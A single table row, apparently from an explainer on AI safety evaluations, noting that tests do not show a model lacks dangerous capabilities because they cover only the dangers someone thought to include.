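| The model has no dangerous capabilities of any kind | No | Tests cover only the dangers that someone thought to include |
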